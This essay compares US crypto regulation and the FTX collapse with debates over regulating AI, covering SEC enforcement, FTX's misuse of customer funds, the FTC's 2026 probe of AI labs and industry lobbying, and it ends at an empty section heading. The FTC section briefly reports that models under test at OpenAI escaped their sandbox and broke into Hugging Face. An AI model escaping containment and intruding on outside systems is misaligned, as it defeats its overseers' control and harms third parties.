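# Crypto regulation and the FTX collapse as precedents for AI policy

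## How the United States regulated crypto, and how FTX failed

People who argue about how to regulate artificial intelligence in the United States often point to the country's experience with cryptocurrency, but they draw conflicting lessons from it. For several years the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks, bonds and other securities, sued crypto companies under laws from the 1930s while Congress debated new ones. The industry spent heavily on elections. In November 2022 FTX, one of the world's largest crypto exchanges, went bankrupt. Months earlier, its founders had begun giving money to AI safety research and other causes favoured by effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good.

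### Tokens, exchanges and the Howey test

A crypto token is an entry in a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep synchronized without a bank coordinating them. Whoever holds the secret key to an entry can transfer it to someone else. Bitcoin, the oldest token, is not issued or run by a company. Companies sold many later tokens to raise money, and promised to build something in which the tokens would have a use.

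Most people buy tokens through an exchange. The customer sends in dollars or crypto, the exchange credits an account, and its software matches buyers with sellers. The exchange usually keeps the tokens, so the customer's balance is a claim on the exchange. A crypto exchange commonly runs the trading venue, holds customers' accounts and settles the trades, while in the stock market separate firms do these jobs.

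The rules that apply to a token depend on whether it is a security. A company that sells a security to the public must register the offering with the SEC and publish audited accounts, unless it qualifies for an exemption. A platform where people trade securities must also register. The securities statutes of 1933 and 1934 list "investment contracts" as a type of security, and the Supreme Court defined that term in 1946 in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* The Howey company sold strips of a Florida orange grove, many of them to hotel guests who knew nothing about growing citrus, along with contracts under which a sister company would tend the trees and pay out the profits. The Court held that this was a sale of securities. Its test has four elements: an investment of money, in a common enterprise, with an expectation of profit, from the efforts of others.

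A federal judge in New York applied the test to a token in September 2020. Kik, a Canadian company with a messaging app, had raised about $100 million in 2017 by selling a token named Kin. Buyers had paid with dollars or ether, another cryptocurrency, which satisfied the first element. Kik had pooled the proceeds and used them to run the business and build the network in which Kin would circulate, so the buyers' fortunes rose or fell together. The judge found an expectation of profit in Kik's sales pitch, because its chief executive had told audiences that the supply of Kin was limited and that its value would rise with demand. That profit depended on the efforts of others, since there was almost nothing to spend Kin on at the time of the sale and only Kik's promised work could change that. Kik argued that people had bought Kin to use as money, but it lost and later agreed to pay a $5 million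 penalty.

The test applies to individual transactions, so the same token can pass it in one sale and fail it in another. In July 2023, a different New York judge ruled that the company Ripple had sold its token XRP as a security in its direct sales to institutions. The judge ruled that Ripple's anonymous sales through exchanges were not sales of a security, because those buyers could not tell whether their money went to Ripple.

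### The SEC and the CFTC

If a token is not a security, federal law generally treats it as a commodity, like wheat or gold, and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) is in charge. The CFTC licenses and supervises markets in derivatives, which are contracts, such as futures and options, whose value depends on the price of something else. In the "spot" market, where people buy the commodity itself, the CFTC can sue over fraud and manipulation, but it cannot make an exchange register or tell it how to look after customers' assets. An exchange that listed only commodities therefore had no federal market supervisor.

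Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from April 2021 to January 2025, argued that most tokens were securities and that the exchanges listing them were breaking the law by not registering. The companies disagreed and called the SEC's lawsuits "regulation by enforcement", meaning that the agency was defining what was legal through litigation instead of published rules.

FTX dealt with nearly every part of this system. John J. Ray III, a restructuring specialist who had overseen what was left of Enron after its collapse, became FTX's chief executive on the day it filed for bankruptcy. *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (Ray, 2022) lists the licences the group held. FTX US, the exchange for American customers, was registered with the Treasury as a money services business and held a set of state money-transmission licences. LedgerX, a subsidiary, offered futures and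 options under CFTC licences, and two other subsidiaries were brokers registered with the SEC. The main exchange, FTX.com, belonged to a company in Antigua and was closed to American users. The bankruptcy included both FTX.com and FTX US. Based on the information he had that week, Ray believed that LedgerX and the two brokers were solvent, and he left them out.

### How FTX collapsed

Sam Bankman-Fried founded a crypto trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017, and launched FTX.com in 2019 with Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. He owned about 90% of Alameda and about 75% of FTX.com's parent company. By his own figures, which Ray's team did not verify, FTX.com held around $15 billion in assets at the end of 2021 and handled about a tenth of the world's crypto trading.

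The two businesses were supposed to be separate, but Alameda was the exchange's largest customer and its market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that others can always trade. Bankman-Fried told customers that FTX kept their deposits apart from company money and would not use them, and that Alameda got no special treatment. Those statements were false, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*, a press release based on the indictment and the trial evidence.

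The SEC's civil complaint of December 2022 described two ways Alameda got hold of customers' deposits. First, for a long time customers deposited dollars with FTX by wiring them to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, and Alameda spent the money. Second, Alameda had special treatment in the exchange's software. FTX let customers trade with borrowed funds if they posted collateral, and the software automatically sold the collateral to cover the loan if its value fell too far. Alameda was exempt from these automatic sales. On Bankman-Fried's instructions, his colleagues had also changed the code so that Alameda could keep withdrawing money after its balance fell below zero, in effect without limit, and other customers' deposits covered the difference.

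The money went into start-up investments, real estate, political contributions and repaying Alameda's own debts. A month after the bankruptcy, the new chief executive, John J. Ray III, told a House committee that the group had spent about $5 billion on businesses and investments from late 2021 through 2022, and had made more than $1 billion in loans and other payments to insiders (Ray, 2022, *Testimony of Mr. John J. Ray III*).

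FTX's own token, FTT, made the structure more fragile. Holders of FTT paid lower trading fees, and FTX used a third of its trading commissions to buy the token back and destroy it, which supported the price. Alameda held a huge amount of FTT and pledged some of it as collateral for loans. So Alameda's ability to borrow depended on the price of FTT, the price of FTT depended on confidence in FTX, and FTX had put its customers' money into Alameda. The SEC later alleged, in a complaint against Wang and Alameda's chief executive Caroline Ellison, that FTT was a security because FTX had marketed it as an investment that would gain from the exchange's growth.

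Crypto prices fell sharply in 2022. Alameda's net asset value dropped from $40 billion to $10 billion, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026), a summary of the later appeal ruling. When lenders wanted their money back, Alameda repaid billions of dollars of loans with FTX customers' funds, and outsiders did not learn of this until the autumn.

On 2 November 2022 the crypto news site CoinDesk published details of a private Alameda balance sheet, dated 30 June, in *Divisions in Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Blur*. The sheet listed $14.6 billion of assets, including $3.66 billion of "unlocked FTT" and $2.16 billion of "FTT collateral". Together these made up about 40% of the listed assets. They also exceeded the $5.1 billion at which FTX's website valued all the FTT in circulation when the article came out, so Alameda could not have sold its holding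 at anything near the stated price. The sheet also listed $8 billion of liabilities, nearly all of them loans. The article did not allege theft, and it acknowledged that the document might cover only part of the firm. Four days later, in a statement quoted in The Block's *Binance to sell FTX token holdings* (2022), Ellison said that it did and that it left out more than $10 billion of other assets.

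On 6 November, the rival exchange Binance announced that it would sell its large holding of FTT. FTX's customers rushed to withdraw, and FTX froze withdrawals, according to *FTX Bankruptcy*, an account of the case by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. A chronology by another law firm, Mayer Brown, says that FTX agreed to sell itself to Binance on 8 November and that Binance pulled out the next day. The Bahamian securities regulator froze the assets of FTX's local subsidiary on 10 November. At about 4:30 the next morning, New York time, Bankman-Fried agreed to resign. Ray's first act as his successor was to put more than 100 companies into Chapter 11, the American procedure that shields a company from its creditors while it reorganises or sells its assets.

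The rush of withdrawals ruined FTX because it no longer had its customers' deposits to return. Nobody would have learned this from its accounts. The September 2022 balance sheet for the FTX.com businesses showed about $2.26 billion of assets and only $466 million of liabilities, but it left out the crypto that customers had deposited and could withdraw at any time. Ray told the court that he had no confidence in the figures. He found no accurate list of bank accounts and no complete list of employees, and he understood that many of the companies had never held a board meeting. Auditors had signed off on the 2021 accounts of both FTX.com's parent and FTX US, but Ray advised the court not to rely on those either.

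### The criminal case and the repayments

Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried in December 2022 at the request of American authorities, and he arrived in the United States later that month (Fortune, 2024). Ellison, Wang and Singh pleaded guilty and testified against him. In November 2023 a jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and on 28 March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. According to the Justice Department, customers lost more than $8 billion, investors in FTX more than $1.7 billion and lenders to Alameda more than $1.3 billion, which together roughly equal the forfeiture.

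Bankman-Fried has maintained since the collapse that FTX was solvent and only short of cash. His argument has some support, because the bankruptcy estate eventually collected enough to pay most claims in full. Some of FTX's investments, especially a stake in the AI company Anthropic, rose greatly in value after the collapse. But the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected his appeal on 12 June 2026. Molly White explains in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* that the judges relied partly on a 2025 Supreme Court decision, *Kousisis v. United States*, under which a person who obtains money through a material lie commits fraud even without intending to cause the victim a financial loss. The assets' later value was therefore irrelevant to his guilt. He asked the Supreme Court in September 2026 to review the case and has applied for a presidential pardon.

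The repayments are separate from the forfeiture. FTX (2026) announced a fifth distribution to creditors, of about $900 million, for 31 July 2026. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) reports that this brought total repayments to 105% of allowed claims for customers of both exchanges, 103% for general creditors and 120% for the smallest claims, and that some claims remain in dispute.

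These percentages are based on the dollar value of each claim, which the bankruptcy court fixed at the prices of 11 November 2022, close to the bottom of the market. The court valued one bitcoin at about $16,900, so a customer who had left one bitcoin on FTX has received about $17,700. Bitcoin passed $100,000 in December 2024. Customers got back more than their accounts were worth in dollars on the day FTX failed, but those who had held bitcoin got far less than their coins would have been worth if FTX had kept them.

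### What followed, 2023 to 2026

- June 2023: the SEC sued Binance on the 5th and Coinbase, the largest American exchange, on the 6th. It accused both of running unregistered securities exchanges, and in November it brought a similar case against a third exchange, Kraken.
- January to May 2025: Gensler left on 20 January, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The SEC's new leadership set up a task force the next day to work out rules for crypto, then dropped the suits against Coinbase in February, Kraken in March and Binance in May.
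- 17 July 2025: the House of Representatives passed the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, or CLARITY Act, by 294 votes to 134. This is the bill on "market structure", which would settle the division between the two agencies. As the bill-tracking site Amendment, in *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025* (2025), summarises it, a token could move from the SEC to the CFTC once its blockchain qualified as "mature". Exchanges for digital commodities would have to register and keep customers' assets separate from their own.
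- 18 July 2025: Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which covers stablecoins, tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must back every coin with cash, short-term government debt or similar assets and publish the make-up of these reserves each month. The Act also states that a payment stablecoin from a permitted issuer is not a security.
- 15 September 2026: the Senate voted 49 to 50 against ending debate on whether even to take up the CLARITY Act, as reported in EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). The motion needed 60 votes.
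- December 2026: the CLARITY Act is still not law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Two House Democrats, Steven Horsford and Josh Gottheimer, have raised the possibility of a revised bill next year, according to EconoTimes' *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027* (2026).

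## Enforcing old laws or writing new ones

### The SEC's cases and the arguments about them

When crypto companies complained that the law was unclear, Gensler told them to "come in and register". Schulp (2024), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on Financial Services* that most of them could not. The registration rules require a token's issuer to provide details of its directors and audited accounts, but some tokens run on software that no single company controls, so nobody can supply these. The rules do not require issuers to disclose what determines the supply of tokens or who can change the software, which buyers would want to know. A registered token could be transferred only under the restrictions that apply to securities, which would make it hard to use for payment. A crypto exchange that registered as a securities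 exchange could have listed only securities, so it could not have offered bitcoin, and it would have had to leave custody and settlement to other firms. Schulp concluded that the SEC's policy amounted to a ban.

Paradigm's *Regulation by Enforcement Isn't Just a Meme*, published while Gensler was still chair, counts 171 projects and individuals that the SEC had taken legal action against since its first crypto case in 2015. Paradigm invests in crypto companies, so it had a stake in the argument. Gensler's SEC accounted for 88 of the actions, and 92% of those involved a registration violation. That figure is weak evidence for Paradigm's claim that the agency went after honest firms instead of fraudsters, because the share under earlier chairs was already about 87%, and a company that fails to register can also commit fraud. The choice of targets changed more, since earlier cases were mostly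 against token issuers or plain fraud, while Gensler's SEC increasingly sued the platforms where people traded.

The SEC could argue in court that a token was a security even when its issuer was not a party to the case. *‘Perfect storm of investor risk’* (Schwartz, 2023) describes an insider trading case against a Coinbase employee in which the agency alleged that several tokens were unregistered securities. Crypto firms filed briefs to dispute the allegation, but the SEC settled with the employee before the court could decide.

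Gensler's defence was that the law was clear and the industry was ignoring it. "Not liking the message is not the same thing as not receiving it," he said in a 2022 speech. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's head of enforcement, said in June 2023 that the industry showed "wholesale noncompliance". Schwartz reports that Grewal thought the Howey test and the SEC's 2019 guidance on it gave companies the information they needed, and that the agency could not be expected to sue the issuers of more than 20,000 tokens one by one. Reiners (2026), a Duke University lecturer who has testified to Congress on crypto several times, adds in *The Crypto Industry Wants America to Become the Bahamas* that Jay Clayton, Gensler's predecessor under Trump, had also said repeatedly that most tokens were securities.

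The SEC's clearest win came against LBRY, a New Hampshire company that sold tokens to fund a file-sharing network. The agency did not accuse LBRY of fraud. LBRY said it had no fair warning because earlier cases involved companies that launched their tokens with a public fundraising sale, which it had not held. In November 2022 a federal judge rejected that defence, seeing the case as an ordinary use of the Howey test, and ruled for the SEC without a trial. LBRY shut down a year later and blamed its debts and the fight with the SEC.

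The results were less clear for tokens that people bought on exchanges. The Ripple ruling had gone against the SEC on these, though the judge later fined the company $125 million for its sales to institutions. In March 2024 another judge in the same New York courthouse let most of the SEC's case against Coinbase go ahead, and refused to distinguish between tokens bought on an exchange and tokens bought from the issuer. In January 2025 she allowed Coinbase to take the question to an appeals court, but the SEC dropped the suit the next month. Ripple and the SEC abandoned their own appeals that August, so more than four years of litigation ended without the appeals court ruling on the issue that mattered most to the exchanges. Meanwhile, a different appeals court had found that the SEC gave inadequate reasons for refusing Coinbase's request for crypto rules.

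Gensler and Schulp were partly arguing about different things. Companies knew that the SEC regarded most tokens as securities, and courts often agreed with it. The critics are more persuasive on the separate question of whether an exchange could obey the law and stay in business. A defender of the SEC can reply that the law was supposed to break up the exchanges' business model. FTX illustrates why the law separates these functions, since it held its customers' assets and let its own trading firm spend them.

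### Whether AI has the same problem

About two weeks after Gensler left office, three Covington & Burling lawyers drew on the crypto precedent to warn AI companies against welcoming the lack of federal rules. In *The Risk And Reward Of Federal Approach To AI Regulation*, Devlin-Brown, Lauber and Andujar (2025) argued that authorities stretch existing laws rather than wait for new ones, and that the result is "a mess". In crypto, the SEC treated tokens as securities, the CFTC claimed authority over crypto options, and prosecutors used money-laundering laws that Congress had written with ordinary currency in mind. The lawyers expected AI to be harder still, because a court would have to divide responsibility for a model's behaviour between the company that built it and the companies that adapted or deployed it, and nobody can say exactly why a model produced a given output.

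A regulator can also create uncertainty by withdrawing advice. In *Clear Rules, Bold Innovation* (2025), Frazier complained that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, had taken down web pages about AI. The pages covered chatbots, children's data and the use of voice assistants' recordings to train models. Frazier compared the effect with the uncertainty that had delayed innovation in crypto, and thought that start-ups would suffer most because large labs can afford lawyers and occasional fines. Some state attorneys general had published their own guidance, but their views could differ, and courts would take years to settle who was right.

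Most of crypto's regulatory trouble came from the question of whether a token was a security, and the comparison with AI is weakest there. A crypto company that guessed wrong could find that its whole business was unlawful. AI companies face no such question under federal consumer law. The FTC Act covers their products as it covers most others, and they do not have to register a model before selling it. The web pages that Frazier missed explained the Act but did not change what it prohibits, so removing them made the law harder to understand without putting anyone's right to operate in doubt.

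Smaller disputes concern how far the law reaches. A practice is "unfair" under the FTC Act if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In 2024 the FTC settled with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, dissented. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson objected that the agency was stretching its authority by penalising a developer for what other people might do with a general-purpose tool. In October 2026 Zweifel-Keegan thought that consumer protection law makes companies answer for what their autonomous agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may not reach as far.

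General law does cover many of AI's harms. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, has argued in an interview that there are plenty of laws to check the AI giants and that the government should use them (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*). Regulators have already acted against familiar kinds of fraud involving AI. The FTC has acted against DoNotPay, which advertised a chatbot as able to do a human lawyer's work, and the SEC has sued companies that raised money for AI products that did not really exist.

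Devlin-Brown and colleagues worry more about a model that works as intended and helps a terrorist build a weapon. No consumer has been deceived in that case, and a lawsuit after the attack comes too late. This seems a stronger reason for new AI laws than any uncertainty about the old ones. Crypto is little help as a precedent here, because FTX's customers lost money, which a bankruptcy court could at least partly return.

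### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the dangers their technology poses to consumers. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes this as the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents. The announcement came amid a surge in security incidents, which companies had begun to disclose in July. In one, models OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

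Reports differ on when the investigation began. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, wrote that it had been going on for weeks and began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, also put the start before the OpenAI incident, "earlier this year". CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates it to the summer. These accounts are consistent if the FTC started in June or early July. The official who spoke to Reuters said only that Ferguson had concerns about the companies before the breach.

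The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. On 14 October it sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas for collecting evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency also asked for marketing materials, which could matter a good deal because a company that advertises safeguards it does not have is deceiving its customers in the ordinary sense.

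On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) also reported that Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day, said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had answered reporters' requests for comment in September. The demand for testimony is the latest known step in the investigation, which may end without a lawsuit.

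State officials have gone further. On the day the FTC sent its demands for documents, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Two weeks earlier, Florida's attorney general had asked a court for a temporary injunction against the company. Devlin-Brown and colleagues had predicted in 2025 that the states would act against AI companies with or without new laws.

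The phrase "regulation by enforcement" has not caught on for the FTC's work on AI. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) instead compares the agency's approach to a fight that began in 1978, when the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary food to children. Congress later cut back the agency's powers. That fight was over a proposed rule, so it is nearly the opposite of the complaint that Gensler brought enforcement cases instead of writing rules.

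The FTC's position resembles the SEC's in some ways. It is applying an old, broad statute while Congress has passed no general AI law, and its chair has spoken publicly about what companies should be liable for. In September the chair, Ferguson, suggested that developers should pay for the harm if agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone. But the FTC has put some of its views on AI in writing. In July it proposed a policy statement, described in Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, which warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws. The risk arises when they do not clearly disclose the change, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026). This is a separate issue from how securely a lab must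 contain a model during testing.

If the FTC sued over a breach like the one at Hugging Face, it might argue that weak containment is an unfair practice. Companies would then have to learn what counts as adequate from complaints and settlements, which is what crypto companies objected to. The FTC has already taken this approach to data security. After hackers stole payment card data from the hotel group Wyndham, the FTC sued the company for poor security, although no FTC rule set a standard for hotels. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that the agency could bring such a case. The Wyndham case is probably a better guide than crypto to a future case against an AI lab. Once the court decided that the statute applied, the remaining question was how much care it required.

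### Whether crypto-specific rules would have stopped FTX

People who wanted new crypto laws often cited FTX as the reason. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, said that 95% of trading had gone offshore because the SEC had failed to make the law clear. Jesse Powell, a co-founder of Kraken, told American lawmakers and regulators that they had driven FTX's kind of business abroad by refusing to offer a workable way to run it under supervision. Representative French Hill said that an earlier version of the market structure bill would prevent another FTX by protecting customers' assets and limiting conflicts of interest.

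Reiners thinks this account is backwards, because FTX chose a country that already had a law written for crypto. The Bahamas passed its Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Act, or DARE Act, in 2020, requiring exchanges to register with the Securities Commission of The Bahamas, meet capital standards and maintain internal controls. FTX moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to Nassau in 2021, and its local subsidiary received approval under the Act that September. Bankman-Fried praised the law in a press release. On paper, the Act prohibited or restricted much of what FTX and Alameda went on to do, but the regulator had no authority over Alameda and lacked the resources to supervise a group of FTX's size. The Bahamas replaced the Act with a stricter one in 2024.

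The Bahamian case disproves the claim that a crypto statute is enough to prevent a collapse. It is weaker evidence about why FTX went there. A company's press release praising its new regulator is little evidence of its motives, and Reiners also mentions taxes and the islands' closeness to the United States. FTX moved its headquarters from Hong Kong, not the United States, which is also a problem for Armstrong and Powell's argument. According to the SEC's complaint, Bankman-Fried had been diverting customers' money to Alameda since the exchange started in 2019, before it had a Bahamian licence.

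Other parts of FTX give supporters of new rules a better argument. Japan also had a law written for crypto exchanges, which required them to keep customers' assets separate from their own. FTX's Japanese customers could withdraw their money again from February 2023, long before most other customers got anything back. LedgerX, which the CFTC supervised under its existing rules for derivatives, stayed out of the bankruptcy. So customers did better where a regulator had made FTX separate their assets, both under a new law in Japan and under an older one in the United States.

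Reiners' main worry about the American bills is that they would put the CFTC, an agency too small for the job, in charge of supervising the trading of most tokens. The CFTC asked for about $400 million for 2026 and has around 640 full-time staff, while the SEC has a budget of about $2 billion and some 5,000 employees. A law on AI safety would have the same problem if the agency in charge had too few people able to inspect a lab's models.

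### Whether to prepare laws before a crash

Congress often writes financial laws after a disaster. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) argues that it should prepare for an AI crash now. Ramzanali, who works on AI policy at Vanderbilt University, means a collapse in investment, not an accident caused by a model. The paper cites a J.P. Morgan forecast of $5 trillion in spending on AI infrastructure over five years, which would need about $650 billion of revenue a year to justify it. If investors lose faith, Congress will hurry and put aside reforms that take time to work out. Ramzanali believes this happened after the 2008 financial crisis. Congress assembled the Dodd-Frank Act quickly, and the largest banks are now bigger than they were before it.

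Some of the proposals deal with the likely causes of a crash. Congress would ban "circular" investments, in which a chip or cloud company buys a stake in an AI company that then spends the money on the investor's products, if these turned out to have helped cause the crash. It would also require companies to disclose how they finance data centres. In the aftermath, the government could buy bankrupt firms' data centres at low prices and run them as a public cloud, and expand unemployment insurance. More ambitious ideas include separating the companies that build models from those that own data centres, and creating a new regulator for AI and digital markets. But Ramzanali proposes no new law for fraud and asks only that the Justice Department enforce existing criminal statutes.

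Ramzanali's main precedents are the dot-com bust, the 2008 crisis and the Enron accounting scandal. Crypto comes up only in passing, because the cloud company CoreWeave used to mine it. But FTX's collapse is a recent example of a crash for which a bill was ready. When the exchange failed in November 2022, the Senate already had a bipartisan bill to give the CFTC authority over crypto spot markets. Bankman-Fried had lobbied for the bill so openly that critics named it after him, and it never became law. Four years later, Congress has not passed a law on crypto exchanges.

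## Industry influence, from FTX and Fairshake to the AI super PACs

### What Bankman-Fried asked Congress for

In August 2022, Senators Debbie Stabenow, a Democrat, and John Boozman, a Republican, introduced the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, which critics nicknamed after Bankman-Fried. The two senators led the Senate Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC because futures trading began with farm products. The bill would have required exchanges to register with the CFTC, keep customers' assets separate from their own, and pay fees to fund the agency's supervision.

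Bankman-Fried had argued for CFTC supervision before the same committee that February. He had commercial reasons to want it, because the agency already supervised LedgerX and seemed easier to work with than Gensler's SEC.

The loudest objections came from supporters of decentralised exchanges, which are blockchain programs that let people trade directly from their own wallets, so no company holds the assets. A draft of the bill leaked in October 2022, and its definitions looked broad enough to cover these programs, which have no staff to register them or file reports. Bankman-Fried added to the alarm that month by publishing his own proposed standards for the industry. Under them, anyone could still publish code, but a firm whose website gave ordinary Americans access to a decentralised exchange might need a licence. Because decentralised exchanges competed with FTX, critics concluded that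 he wanted Congress to restrict his rivals. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, also objected, but because it thought the CFTC was too small for the job, as Reiners later did, and too friendly to the industry.

The bill also required customers' assets to be kept separate, a rule FTX was secretly breaking. That counts in Bankman-Fried's favour, but only a little, because FTX.com was closed to Americans and the law would mainly have applied to FTX US. After the collapse, he told a Vox reporter in messages that his public support for regulation had been just PR.

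Bankman-Fried's disclosed donations for the 2022 elections came to about $40 million, nearly all of it for Democrats. The largest share, $27 million, went to Protect Our Future, a super PAC, or committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The group, whose stated cause was pandemic preparedness, spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate with ties to effective altruism who lost a Democratic House primary in Oregon. Another FTX executive, Ryan Salame, gave more than $20 million to Republicans and later pleaded guilty to a conspiracy to make unlawful political contributions. Prosecutors alleged that Bankman-Fried used colleagues as donors to gain influence in both parties without attaching his name to the donations, and that more than $100 million of customers' money went into politics.

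### The "SBF strategy" and OpenAI's record

In February 2025 the newsletter From the New World accused AI companies of following an "SBF strategy" of asking Congress for strict regulation and shaping the rules to hurt competitors more than incumbents. It was responding to a Paris speech in which Vice President JD Vance said that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, officials should ask whom the rules would benefit. The newsletter mainly criticized Anthropic, in which FTX had invested, and the AI safety groups that Bankman-Fried had funded.

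The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. The lawyers and tests that a licence requires would burden a start-up more than a large lab. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could be in the same position as the decentralised exchanges, because they could not comply with a licence that required them to monitor or withdraw a model after release. But a company that proposes a rule that favours it may have other reasons for doing so.

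OpenAI is a good test of the charge that leading companies seek regulation to hold back competitors, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for licensing. In May 2023 he told a Senate hearing that government intervention would be "critical" to reduce the risks of powerful models (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). He proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*). The charge fits OpenAI's position at the time well, since it had released GPT-4 two months earlier and had few close rivals. It is harder to square with Altman's statement to the senators that new laws should not hold back smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers.

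Two years later, Altman had changed his mind. Goldman reports that at a hearing in May 2025 he asked for "sensible regulation" that would not slow American companies in their race with China. He told the senators that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing a model.

He held to this in June 2026, just after President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily let the government test their models for up to 30 days before release. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, Altman went to Washington and urged lawmakers to give the Commerce Department more money and scientists for testing models, and to reject any requirement for federal sign-off.

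By September, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was asking for more, including independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Such a gate is hard to tell apart from the approvals that Altman opposed in June, unless someone other than the government decides whether a model has passed. OpenAI has also endorsed a plan for compulsory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

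A company following the SBF strategy would be expected to keep supporting licensing as it grew richer and faced more competitors. OpenAI dropped the idea when Washington turned against AI regulation, and moved back towards mandatory rules after the breach embarrassed it. This looks more like adjusting to current politics than a lasting plan to burden rivals. It doesn't prove good faith, and a cynic could say that OpenAI asks for whatever hurts it least at the time.

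Anthropic has asked for rules more consistently, so the charge that it wants them in order to hold back start-ups is harder to dismiss in its case. But California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would do little to help a company hold back start-ups.

The idea of a self-regulatory body for AI raises a similar suspicion, because the companies would pay for their own regulator. The proposals are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects them and can expel them, under the SEC's supervision. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recounts proposing an AI version in April 2026, which Google took up in June. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded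 body in which independent experts would review models under federal oversight. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, objects that such a body could shut a lab out of the market, and that the Constitution does not let private parties hold that kind of power without close government supervision. Close supervision would bring back the delays that self-regulation is meant to avoid. Frazier thinks this has already happened in the securities industry, where Congress left the exchanges largely to govern themselves in 1934 and greatly expanded the SEC's control over them in 1975. He would prefer several specialised testing bodies, each under an existing agency, with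 the government keeping the power to block a release. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, written for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, accepts self-regulation only as part of a wider system and warns against rules that lock in a few incumbents at the public's expense.

### Fairshake's method

After FTX failed, the rest of the crypto industry put its political money into Fairshake, a super PAC network backed chiefly by Coinbase, Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake spent about $135 million on the 2024 elections, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*, a critical account from 2025.

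Fairshake raised a very large sum, made sure politicians knew about it, and used it to help friends in both parties and attack a few prominent opponents. Its ads often didn't mention crypto. In California's Senate primary, they called the Democrat Katie Porter a "liar" and a "bully" and falsely suggested that she had taken money from drug and oil companies. A Coinbase employee told the New Yorker, in remarks quoted by Transformer, that the purpose was to target what politicians are most sensitive about, re-election, rather than to explain crypto. In Ohio, Fairshake's network spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic critic of the industry who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost, and Fairshake took credit for his defeat.

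Most voters had no strong opinion about crypto, so the industry lost nothing by campaigning on other subjects. It could also hope to influence politicians it had not spent money against, because they had seen Porter and Brown lose. The next Congress passed the stablecoin law within seven months of taking office.

### Leading the Future and Public First

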